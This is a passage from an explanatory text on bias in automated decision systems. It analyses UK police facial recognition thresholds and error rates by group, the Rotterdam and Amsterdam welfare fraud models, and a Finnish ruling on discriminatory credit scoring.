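| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

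At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black women produced false matches almost 100 times as often as searches for white women. That ratio is imprecise because the rate for white women is probably based on a single false match in about 800 searches. At 0.7, the ratio is only about five, but the gap in percentage points is much larger, and most searches for a Black woman who is not in the database return someone else. The ratio alone is therefore a poor measure of the harm a threshold does.

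At a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm made no false matches, but it found 98 per cent of the Asian volunteers, 91 per cent of the white volunteers and 87 per cent of the Black volunteers. The strict threshold replaced the difference in false matches between groups with a smaller difference in misses, which are less harmful than false matches in a police search.

### The police raise the threshold, then lower it

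Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a match to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision the following month after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent.

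Nobody reported how many of the lost matches were correct, so that fall does not show how many criminals the police would have missed. The laboratory's photographs were mostly sharp, and at a threshold of 0.9 the system still found 92 per cent of the people in them. Pictures from security cameras tend to score lower, so the police may have lost many correct matches along with the false ones.

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use, but it wrote in its summary that, at the operational setting, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, only thresholds of about 0.8 or lower reach that figure, which suggests that the police use one of these. At those thresholds, Black women had false matches in 10 per cent of searches or more.

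In defence, the Home Office said that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every result, and that police treat a match as a lead, not as evidence. It also bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The inspectors' findings weaken this defence. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know they needed further evidence before acting on a match, and in a few cases officers relied on matches too heavily.

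In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the data protection regulator's deputy head called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners attributed the absence of known harm more to luck than to design. Nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match.

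### A replacement without errors

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of the new algorithm on the same volunteers. Two pictures of the same person always scored at least 3,981, and the highest score for two different people was 3,051. (Each company has its own scale.) At any threshold between these numbers, the algorithm made no mistakes, so error rates did not differ between groups.

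This is a large improvement, but errors could still occur in use. An algorithm that produced a false match in one search out of 10,000 would probably have produced none in 3,914. For rare errors, the laboratory assumes that the false match rate grows in proportion to the size of the database. The police database is about 100 times as large as the one in the test, so a rate of one in 10,000 would become one in 100. The scores might also overlap for blurred or badly lit pictures.

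The gap between groups reappeared when the laboratory deliberately set the threshold too low. At that setting, 5 per cent of all searches produced a false match, compared with 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.2 per cent for white women, but the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested software that scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if any difference between groups is not statistically significant, which makes small tests easier to pass. At a threshold of 55, which some deployments have used, only three volunteers (an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man) set off a false alert. That was too few to establish a difference between groups, so the laboratory judged the system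 equitable. At a threshold of 50, there were more false alerts and the difference became significant, so the laboratory judged the system inequitable when used with a watchlist of 18,000 faces.

### Evidence that training images cause the gaps

In its 2019 tests, NIST found that some Chinese algorithms reversed the usual pattern and made more false matches among Europeans. Chinese developers probably train on more East Asian faces, so the reversal fits the explanation that networks are worse at telling apart people from groups underrepresented in their training images. It also counts against the idea that some groups' faces are inherently harder to tell apart. But NIST did not see the training sets, and developers in different countries may also differ in how they design and test their networks.

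Companies improved their products after *Gender Shades*. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

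Microsoft said it had collected new training images with attention to skin tone, sex and age. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that general progress in the field doesn't fully explain the improvement. But Microsoft said it had also improved the classifier, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new images alone. The companies also knew what kind of test to expect, and guessing someone's sex is a simpler task than recognising them.

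Experiments with known training sets give stronger evidence about the role of training images. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) compared networks trained on different racial mixes of faces. A network trained only on African faces was less biased than one trained on a balanced set, so the mix affected the gap between groups, but equal numbers did not minimize it. This agrees with the theoretical result of Sarao Mannelli and colleagues that some groups need more training examples than others to reach the same accuracy.

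In *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained 42 networks on images with different shares of men and women, and found that balanced training data did not produce balanced accuracy. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Sukthanker and colleagues (2023) searched through many network designs and found some that were both more accurate and fairer than the standard ones, without needing new photographs. A company could therefore reduce a gap between groups by changing the network's design, even if unbalanced images helped to cause that gap.

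### Lighting and cameras

Poor photographs are an alternative to unrepresentative training images as an explanation for the differences in error rates between groups, mainly for misses, where the system fails to match two pictures of the same person. According to NIST, dim light can underexpose dark-skinned faces, bright light can overexpose fair ones, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. Each of these problems makes two pictures of the same person look less alike. A poor photograph is therefore a weakly relevant input, like a credit file with little history.

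Recognition rates in the Corsight test varied with conditions, even though all the filming days were sunny. The system recognised 84 per cent of the volunteers on the watchlist in Oxford Street on one day and 93 per cent at Piccadilly Circus on another. The range across ethnic groups and sexes was slightly narrower and was not statistically significant.

Lighting explains false matches less well, since NIST finds them even in excellent photographs. Poor lighting of dark skin also can't easily explain why Cognitec's algorithm made false matches in 9.9 per cent of searches for Black women but only 0.4 per cent for Black men. NIST suggests two other explanations, that a group was underrepresented in the training images and that some people's faces are anatomically similar. Both could be true, because a network trained on more examples may learn to detect subtler differences.

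### Who is in the database, and whom the police search for

Most false matches are between people of the same sex and ethnicity, so the composition of the database matters as well. If false matches are rare, a formula from NIST (2022) gives the chance that a search for someone in group B produces one:

chance for B ≈ (B–B false match rate × photographs of B) + (B–A false match rate × photographs of A)

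Suppose that an algorithm falsely matches two people in group A once in 100 million comparisons, two people in group B once in 10 million, and people from different groups never. If the database holds 900,000 photographs of A and 100,000 of B, the chance that a search returns a false match is 0.9 per cent for someone in A and 1 per cent for someone in B, so an audit of these searches would find almost no gap. With 500,000 photographs of each group, the same algorithm gives 0.5 per cent for A and 5 per cent for B.

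Although the rates in the first database are nearly equal, each person from B in it is ten times as likely as each person from A to be the false match in a search for someone from their own group. Tests like the British one use a balanced database to expose differences in the algorithm's accuracy between groups, but because the database is balanced, their error rates don't predict the rates in real searches.

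Who is falsely matched also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would be the top false match with Cognitec's threshold at 0.7. If the police searched equally often for each group, 37 per cent of these people would be Black women and 4 per cent white men. If searches followed arrest figures, 9 per cent would be Black women and 29 per cent white men. Black women would still be overrepresented, since they account for about 1 per cent of those arrests, compared with 69 per cent for white men. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can have a larger effect than bias in the algorithm.

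### Narrowing down the cause

In the two British tests of database searches, the laboratory gave Cognitec's and Idemia's algorithms the same pictures of the same volunteers and almost identical databases. At a threshold where 2.7 per cent of searches overall produced false matches, Cognitec's rates were 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.1 per cent for white women. Idemia's rates were much closer together, even at a threshold where the overall rate was 5 per cent. Lighting, cameras and the make-up of the database can't explain that contrast, so it must come from something in the algorithms.

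The tests can't show why some algorithms are more biased than others. The algorithms may differ in training images, network design, or age. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions of its software had greatly reduced the bias, and that one update had completely replaced the part that finds faces in a picture (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). An old network trained on balanced images and a new one trained on skewed images could produce the same error rates. As with the name tests of hiring tools, only the company could separate the causes, by retraining its network on different images.

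Even so, training images seem to matter more in face recognition than the number of cases did in most of the experiments on tabular data. One difference is that a face network, like the networks in the photograph experiments, has to learn which features to measure, and these may vary from group to group.

Face recognition also involves less noise than credit scoring, because a good photograph nearly determines whose face it is, while a credit file can't show for certain who will lose a job next year. Idemia's algorithm told apart all the volunteers except one pair of identical twins, whose comparisons the laboratory left out of its false match figures. With so little noise, most of the remaining error comes from the network and what it learned, and better training can reduce it. But a dark, blurred frame from a security camera may show too little detail for any algorithm to recognise the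 face.

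## Inside two welfare fraud models: Rotterdam and Amsterdam

The people who tested hiring tools and face recognition could see what a system did, but usually not the data it had learned from. Two Dutch cities disclosed more about their welfare fraud models. Rotterdam had used its model from 2017 to 2021 to choose welfare recipients for investigation, and Amsterdam abandoned its model in 2023 after a trial. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined both.

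### How Rotterdam used its scores

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits, too many for the city to check regularly, so it used a model to help choose whom to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model, and the city took over its development in 2018. The model gave each recipient a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that the person was breaking the welfare rules. Each year, the city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. According to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), the city investigated up to 6,000 people a year in all and used the model to choose at most a third of them.

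Some of these people only had to send in bank statements or proof of address. Others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to a lower benefit, a large repayment or no benefit at all. In 2021, the model selected Pepita Ceelie, who is chronically ill. She had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. The city closed her case after more than five months, having found no wrongdoing.

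The model did not decide anyone's benefit. According to the city government's privacy assessment, *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), the official who carries out a check does not know how the city selected the person. This is a useful safeguard because officials who knew someone had a high score might look harder and find more.

### Rebuilding the scoring

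Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of cities for their models, and only Rotterdam handed one over. It supplied the code, the finished model and its own evaluations, but withheld the training data to protect people's privacy. Instead it sent charts of how each input was distributed. The city had mistakenly left the real records of the people in the training set, without their names, in the file behind the charts. The reporters used these records for their tests.

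The model consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts people using up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and each answer determines the next question. The person gets a number at the end of each tree, and the model adds up the 500 numbers and converts the total to a score. Training builds the trees one after another, so that each corrects some of the errors of those before it. Men and women can get different follow-up questions, so the same fact may raise one person's score and lower another's. An input therefore has no single weight that shows its effect, as it would in a weighted sum.

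The reporters therefore ran two kinds of test. They compared the scores of real groups in the training data, such as men and women, to see which groups the model flags more often. They also made two copies of the data, set everyone's sex to male in one and to female in the other, and scored both to isolate the effect of that single fact. Like the city, they counted the top 10 per cent of scores as high risk.

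The second test can create profiles that are rare in reality, such as a parent over 60 with a small child, and the model's scores for these profiles mean little. The reporters also repeated their tests on an artificial dataset with similar patterns and mostly got similar results.

### What the inputs could reveal about fraud

Of the model's 315 inputs, 54 were caseworkers' subjective judgements, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The reporters could measure how an input changed the score but not how well it predicted the outcome, because the city did not tell them what each past investigation had found. Whether an input was relevant is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

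A caseworker could record, for example, that a person's "clothing, makeup, and/or hairstyle are unsuitable for job application". This judgment may be relevant to the person's chances of finding work, but it depends on the caseworker's taste and has no obvious connection with hidden income or an unreported lodger.

The model handled written comments even more crudely. It converted any comment to 1 and an empty field to 0, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as the opposite remark. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model would use their notes. Although fields such as "attitude" seemed to describe character, whether they were filled in was partly a proxy for fluency in Dutch. Lighthouse Reports found that people with poor Dutch were less likely to have comments in these fields, and that the empty fields slightly raised the score of a hypothetical migrant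 worker.

About 20 inputs measured language skill, which has a more plausible link to breaking the rules. Recipients must promptly report small changes in their household and finances through a procedure that many do not understand, and people who read Dutch badly may well make more mistakes. But a mistake on a form is not evidence of intent to cheat, and language is also a proxy for ethnic origin. The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned about this in *Gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report on the city's algorithms that singled out low literacy. A later audit was much milder, according to Gemeente.nu, a news site for local government. Another input stored the person's language as a number. About half the people had a 0, and the city did not know what the 0 meant.

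The length of a person's current or last relationship might matter because benefits depend partly on who shares a home, and someone whose partner has just moved in or out may have failed to report it. But the number of days a relationship lasted is only loosely related to whether someone failed to report a move, and the city could ask about the household directly.

Whether a person plays sport is harder to defend as an input. It might reflect health or spare money, but neither shows that someone has broken a rule. A model can still use such an input if it happens to correlate with the label in the training set. Even if none of the 315 inputs were related to the outcome, about 16 would pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance.

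The Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit asked a committee of five, including academics and ombudsman staff, for independent advice on the Rotterdam model. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, the committee (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) considered 17 inputs and accepted six: age, missed appointments, reminders to send in information, taking part in a work programme, type of household, and whether the rule on sharing living costs applied. It argued that a missed appointment is relevant because it suggests that a person is not cooperating. It rejected the other 11, including professional appearance, assertiveness, low literacy, postcode, sex, number of children and visits to a psychologist. It also ruled out comment fields reduced to a yes or no.

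### Past investigations as a training set

The training set covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with 21 per cent of the people the city checked at random.

The gap arose from how the city had chosen whom to investigate. It had picked some people at random and others after anonymous tips, and had run "theme" investigations of whole categories, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The results of all these investigations went into the training set. The city also retrained the model every year on results for people whom earlier versions had selected, so the model could learn from its own past selections.

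Lighthouse Reports explains how such a mixture can create a false pattern even if no investigator is prejudiced. Suppose 20 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women break the rules. The city checks 1,000 men at random and finds 200 breaches. It checks 1,000 women after tips, which are right half the time, and finds 500. Every label is correct, but a model trained on these cases will learn that women are two and a half times as likely to break the rules. The city declined to say how it had selected the people in the training set, so outsiders don't know which groups this affected.

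People under 27 were almost absent from the training data. They make up 6.9 per cent of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative training set of this size would have had about 880 of them, but this one had 52. Yet age was the most important input, with nearly three times the effect of the next one, and younger people got higher scores. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.56.

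Even if the 52 had been typical of their age group, they would have been too few to learn much from. If half of them had broken a rule, the margin of error on that figure would be about 14 percentage points. A decision tree gives the same value to everyone below its lowest age cutoff, so it may have scored a 22-year-old largely on the records of people around 30. The sample is too small to show whether that was too harsh or too lenient. It also can't explain the whole effect of age, because scores fell with each decade of age among older people too.

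### Better than chance, but not by much

The city's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent more accurate than choosing people at random. If accuracy here means the share of investigations that find a breach, checking 100 people at random would find 21 cases, while checking 100 people chosen by the model would find about 32 and investigate about 68 people who had done nothing wrong.

The city also shared a graph that plots, at each cutoff, how many rule-breakers the model finds against how many innocent people it flags. The line was only slightly above the diagonal that guessing would produce, for an AUC a little over 0.5. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed it for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing".

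The city, however, concluded in its privacy assessment that the model predicted well. It reported that from 2018 to 2021, investigations based on the model led to a higher share of stopped benefits and repayments than random or theme investigations did. Both accounts can be factually right, because a weak model can find more cases than random selection and still be wrong about most of the people it selects. But the city's conclusion is much further from the evidence than the description "random guessing", which slightly understates the model's performance.

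The model had many inputs and still predicted poorly, so most of what determines whether someone breaks a rule must have been noise or something the model could not learn from this sample. The results don't show how much of the poor performance came from noise and how much from the choice of cases.

### Whom the model flagged

The table shows how many times as likely the first group in each row was to be in the high-risk category.

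| Groups compared | Real people in the data | Only this fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Has not passed the Dutch language requirement, against has passed | Almost 2 | Over 1.5 |
| Poor Dutch on all the proficiency inputs, against good | Not reported | 2.2 |
| Parents, against people without children | Just over 2 | Only slightly above 1 |
| Women, against men | Above 1 | 1.25 |

Parenthood itself had little effect. Parents scored higher mainly because of facts that go with having children, such as having been in a relationship. Being a woman, by contrast, had a larger effect than the difference in average scores suggested. Women scored only 0.01 higher than men on average, but changing only sex from male to female raised the score by almost 0.02, so other differences between women and men had offset part of the penalty. In the artificial dataset, men were slightly more likely to be flagged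 overall, although being a woman still raised the score. An audit that compared only the two groups' flagging rates could have missed the penalty for being a woman.

Small effects also add up. The reporters started with a typical 30-year-old man, who ranked about 10,200 places below the cutoff for investigation. Changing his gender to female moved him 4,542 places closer. Having two children added 2,134 places, being single after a long relationship added 3,267, and having trouble paying bills added 1,959. The resulting profile, a single mother, was above the cutoff, although only eight of her 315 inputs differed from the man's.

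These figures show who gets flagged, but not whether the flags are wrong. The reporters did not have the outcomes, so they could not tell whether mothers or people with poor Dutch broke the rules more often. The city could have checked this. Its code included a test for groups that were over-represented among the high scores, but the city never ran it. It did run similar tests, found bias, and changed the inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021.

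### What counted as fraud

The label covered both deliberate and unintentional breaches, so a person who hid a job and a person who filled in a form wrongly both counted as positive cases. This probably made prediction harder, since the two have little in common. It also made the scores easy to misinterpret. If people with poor Dutch make more honest mistakes, the model correctly learns from its language inputs that they break more rules, but anyone who reads the score as a measure of fraud will wrongly conclude that they are less honest.

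The city denied that it was using these checks to look for fraud. In a reply to the city council, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), it described them as periodic conversations that mostly turn up errors, which recipients benefit from correcting early. It said fraud investigations were a separate procedure that began with a concrete tip or signal and used no algorithm. If the checks worked as the city described, it was reasonable to combine mistakes with fraud, and language skill was a relevant input.

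El Aazani and colleagues took this argument seriously. They would allow more inputs, including low literacy, if the checks were meant to help people get their paperwork right. But they judged that in practice the checks were closer to strict control than to a service, and that people experienced an invitation as an accusation. The city's earlier name for the project, "analytics uitkeringsfraude" (welfare fraud analytics), supports their judgment.

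Labels that were correct when recorded can become outdated when the rules change. Since 2020 the city has relaxed its rules on how much money recipients can accept from friends and family, and on adults living together, so some people labelled as rule-breakers in the training data would be within the rules today. Gemeente Rotterdam (2024) reported that 89 per cent of the checks in 2023 found the benefit lawful, compared with about 79 per cent of the earlier random checks. The rule changes may explain part of the difference, but the two groups of people checked may also have differed.

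### Rotterdam's plan for a successor

The city's January 2023 privacy assessment describes a planned model that would correct several of these faults. The model would train only on people the city had selected at random over the previous five years, which would remove the false patterns that tips and theme investigations create.

A random sample would still include too few people from small groups. A sample of 1,000 recipients would include about 69 people under 27. If 21 per cent of them had broken a rule, the model would have about 15 young rule-breakers from which to learn how they differ from other young people.

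The assessment also wrongly states that a model trained on random cases is by definition more effective than random selection. Random cases make the training set representative, but the model can still learn chance patterns from them, or the inputs may contain nothing useful. The city did plan to test the model on cases kept out of training, and required it to outperform random selection by at least 1 per cent, a very low threshold.

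To avoid proxies, the city would drop any input whose correlation with a protected characteristic, such as sex, age or origin, was 0.3 or higher, and look more closely at those between 0.25 and 0.3. This rule would catch strong proxies but not combinations of weak ones. Suppose ten inputs each have a correlation of 0.2 with origin and are uncorrelated with one another. All ten pass, but the weighted sum that best predicts origin has a correlation of 0.63 with it (the square root of 10 × 0.2²), more than twice the limit.

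The city planned a second check for that reason. If 40 per cent of recipients were women, 40 per cent of the people the model selected should be women. This test would show how combined proxies affected who was selected, but not whether the model's mistakes differed between the groups. The city had paused work on the model by mid-2023, and told reporters it was selecting people at random in the meantime.

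### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019 and knew about the earlier failures, including the national childcare benefits affair. Smart Check also had a narrower task, which was to screen new applications for welfare, not everyone already receiving it. It was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which applications go to the investigations department. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the existing investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

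The model had 15 inputs, including previous benefits, the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It made some of these choices after objections from the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council still wanted the project stopped, arguing that the method was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

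Amsterdam also chose a type of model that is easier to explain than Rotterdam's 500 decision trees. The model scored each application, and any that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The training data had more familiar weaknesses. Amsterdam had 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether each case had been "investigation worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation, which left room for label bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* also reports that over 50 per cent of the training cases had a positive label, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

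### Four ways to count a wrong suspicion

Before relying on the model, Amsterdam tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city also calculated how often its caseworkers wrongly flagged each group, which few organisations do.

How biased the first model looks depends on the measure.

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
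|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first three measures the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants. By the last it was harder on Dutch ones, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. Both can happen because the two groups differed in the share of applications that reviewers thought deserved investigation. The table implies that this was about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the others. (The third row is the false positive rate.)

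The city chose the second measure, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. It wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups, and it considered the share of flags that were wrong mainly a measure of efficiency. The choice is defensible, but the measure relies on reviewers' judgements of who deserved investigation. If the reviewers were too suspicious of foreigners, some of the non-Dutch applicants they counted as correctly flagged were really false positives, and the true gap was larger than the table shows.

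### Reweighting the training data

The first model did not use nationality as an input, but it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30 per cent more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

To correct this, the city gave more weight in training to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. For example, if 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants were labelled as deserving investigation, weights of 1.25 and 0.83 would make each group count as about 50. Similar weights for the other applicants would keep each group's total at 100. Nationality would then no longer predict the label, so inputs that served only as proxies for nationality would not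 help the model predict the label either.

This method aims to remove the difference between the groups' labels, whether it came from prejudiced caseworkers or from real differences in the applications. In the test, the shares of Western and non-Western applicants whom the model wrongly flagged became almost equal, as did the shares of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the national register of algorithms, reported that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost every sensitive characteristic.

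But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged, by about as much as before. The first model had already treated full-time parents worse than other applicants, and this gap grew. A likely reason is that reweighting changed how much the model relied on inputs that differed between nationalities, and some of those inputs also differed between parents and other people. According to an article on the Pulitzer Center website, a city spokesperson later confirmed that the bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

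The gap in the share of flags that were wrong also grew. When groups differ in how many cases deserve investigation, an imperfect model can't be equal on every measure, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it calls trade-offs between these measures mathematically guaranteed and compares them to whack-a-mole.

### The live pilot

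In the spring and summer of 2023 (sources differ on the months), the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. On these applications, the model's bias was in the opposite direction from before.

| Stage | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
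| First model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| After reweighting | Almost equal | Men |
| Live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also failed at its main task, because it flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was hardly more likely to be right. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the council it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot with such bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

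### Why did it fail?

Lighthouse Reports thinks the model failed partly because the cutoff was too low, since positive cases were far more common in the training set than among real applicants. If half the training cases are positive, a score of 0.56 means a 56 per cent chance that a case is positive. If only 7 per cent of real applicants deserve investigation, and the two groups are otherwise alike, the same score means a chance of about 9 per cent. The 7 per cent is the share that caseworkers flagged, and the true share may differ. The city could have raised the cutoff and flagged fewer people.

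A low cutoff does not explain why the bias changed direction. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021, so that a correction fitted to the 2021 data overshot. Chance may also have contributed, since 1,600 applications leave few wrong flags in each group. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. With rates of 20 and 24.4 per cent, it would be about one time in 30.

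The labels are another possible explanation. Caseworkers, too, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. A flag counts as wrong only if an investigator decides the application was sound, so if investigators gave these groups the benefit of the doubt, any method of flagging would seem biased against them. But the experts who reviewed the first model's flags found the opposite pattern, so this could be only part of the explanation.

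The people involved also disagreed about the project's future. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months to test and refine the model. The extra time would have helped if the problem was the cutoff or a small sample. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, concluded that it had been unfortunate to start with one of the most complicated systems, and that the city would not use AI to judge welfare applications again.

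Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised Amsterdam, thought that no amount of refinement could have fixed the city's model. He had warned before the pilot that equalising results by nationality would not protect subgroups such as migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. Each added characteristic makes the subgroup smaller and bias against it harder to detect. He also objected to judging people by what others had done, and asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

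Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it was also a choice, because the work went back to caseworkers whose decisions the city's own test had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethics consultant, asked why people held the model to a higher standard than the staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times.

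Berkers and Chen are right that the model should be compared with the caseworkers, not with perfection. But even by that comparison, the pilot gave the city little reason to prefer the model. The model was no better than the caseworkers at finding cases, it flagged more people, and it had wrongly flagged different groups at each stage. The city also could not compare the two on the same applications, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

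### What access to the models could not settle

Rotterdam's model gives the clearest evidence of bad inputs. Reducing a comment field to 1 or 0 strips it of its meaning, a flaw that is visible without any data on outcomes. Amsterdam removed almost all inputs of that kind, but its first model still wrongly flagged non-Western applicants nearly twice as often. The remaining 15 inputs may have contained proxies, the past investigations may have been unrepresentative, or the caseworkers' labels may have been biased. Any combination of these would fit the results.

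Outsiders could not separate these causes in either city. In Rotterdam they had the model and the inputs but no labels, so they could measure who got high scores but not whether those scores were correct. In Amsterdam they had error counts for eight ways of dividing the applicants, but the city ran the analyses on its own computers because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. The city also could not fully reproduce its earlier results. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but it could not verify them independently.

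Even complete records would have the selective labels problem, because a city learns the truth only about people it investigates. The best evidence would come from random checks by investigators who don't know the score, with the results broken down by group. Rotterdam had carried out random checks for years, but it did not give the reporters the outcomes or tell them which people in the training set it had chosen at random.

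## What regulators and courts have found, and what the law asks of data

Rotterdam could refuse to tell reporters how it had chosen its training cases. A regulator or a court can demand such records, so official findings are often the best evidence of what a system used as inputs. But officials can often decide whether someone broke a rule without measuring how many people the system misjudged.

### Finland: refused credit for being a man who spoke Finnish

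In July 2015, the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties from rural Finland who was trying to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he had no payment defaults in the lender's own records or in the credit register, and the lender did not ask about his income. An outside scoring service had rated him by his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. It gave points according to how common poor credit records were in each group, so men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

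In effect, the man's score was his group's average. If 12 per cent of people who share his sex, age, language and area have poor credit records, and the lender's limit is 10 per cent, the lender would refuse all of them, including the 88 per cent with good records.

Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal banned the practice on 21 March 2018, according to a notice on the European Data Protection Board's website, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019). The tribunal backed the ban with a conditional fine of €100,000. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, from Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, describes the ruling as a finding of direct multiple discrimination, meaning that the lender openly treated the man worse on several protected grounds at once. The company said it would appeal but did not, so the decision is final.

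FIN-FSA (2020), a notice from Finland's financial regulator, reports that of the four inputs, the tribunal ruled out sex without exception and found using language as an input particularly reprehensible. The tribunal thought age might be acceptable, mainly for young people. The regulator advised other banks to consider these interpretations and reminded them that they are responsible for their credit decisions even if they buy the scores from someone else.

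The case did not depend on the group statistics being wrong. The tribunal went further on residence, saying that no one could deduce a person's ability to pay from where they live, even with statistical methods. That is doubtful as a general claim, because default rates can differ between areas, but it is reasonable to say that an address is weak evidence about any one person. The official summaries give no error rates, so they do not show how many other good borrowers the score had excluded.

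The lender defended its scoring on economic grounds. In a statement on the Equinet website, Finland's ombudsman acknowledged that statistical methods are often quick and cheap, and said that other lenders appeared to use similar scoring. The obvious alternative is to ask applicants about their income, which also follows from the theory of noise. Deleting sex from the score would have helped this man but lowered women's scores, much as Kelley and colleagues found in their simulations of lending.

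The data protection ombudsman later examined another of Svea Ekonomi's rules, a fixed upper age limit for credit. According to the EDPB notice, he rejected it because age alone does not describe a person's solvency or willingness to pay. He also ordered the company to explain the logic of its automated decisions to the applicant who had complained.

### Massachusetts: the default rate of a borrower's college

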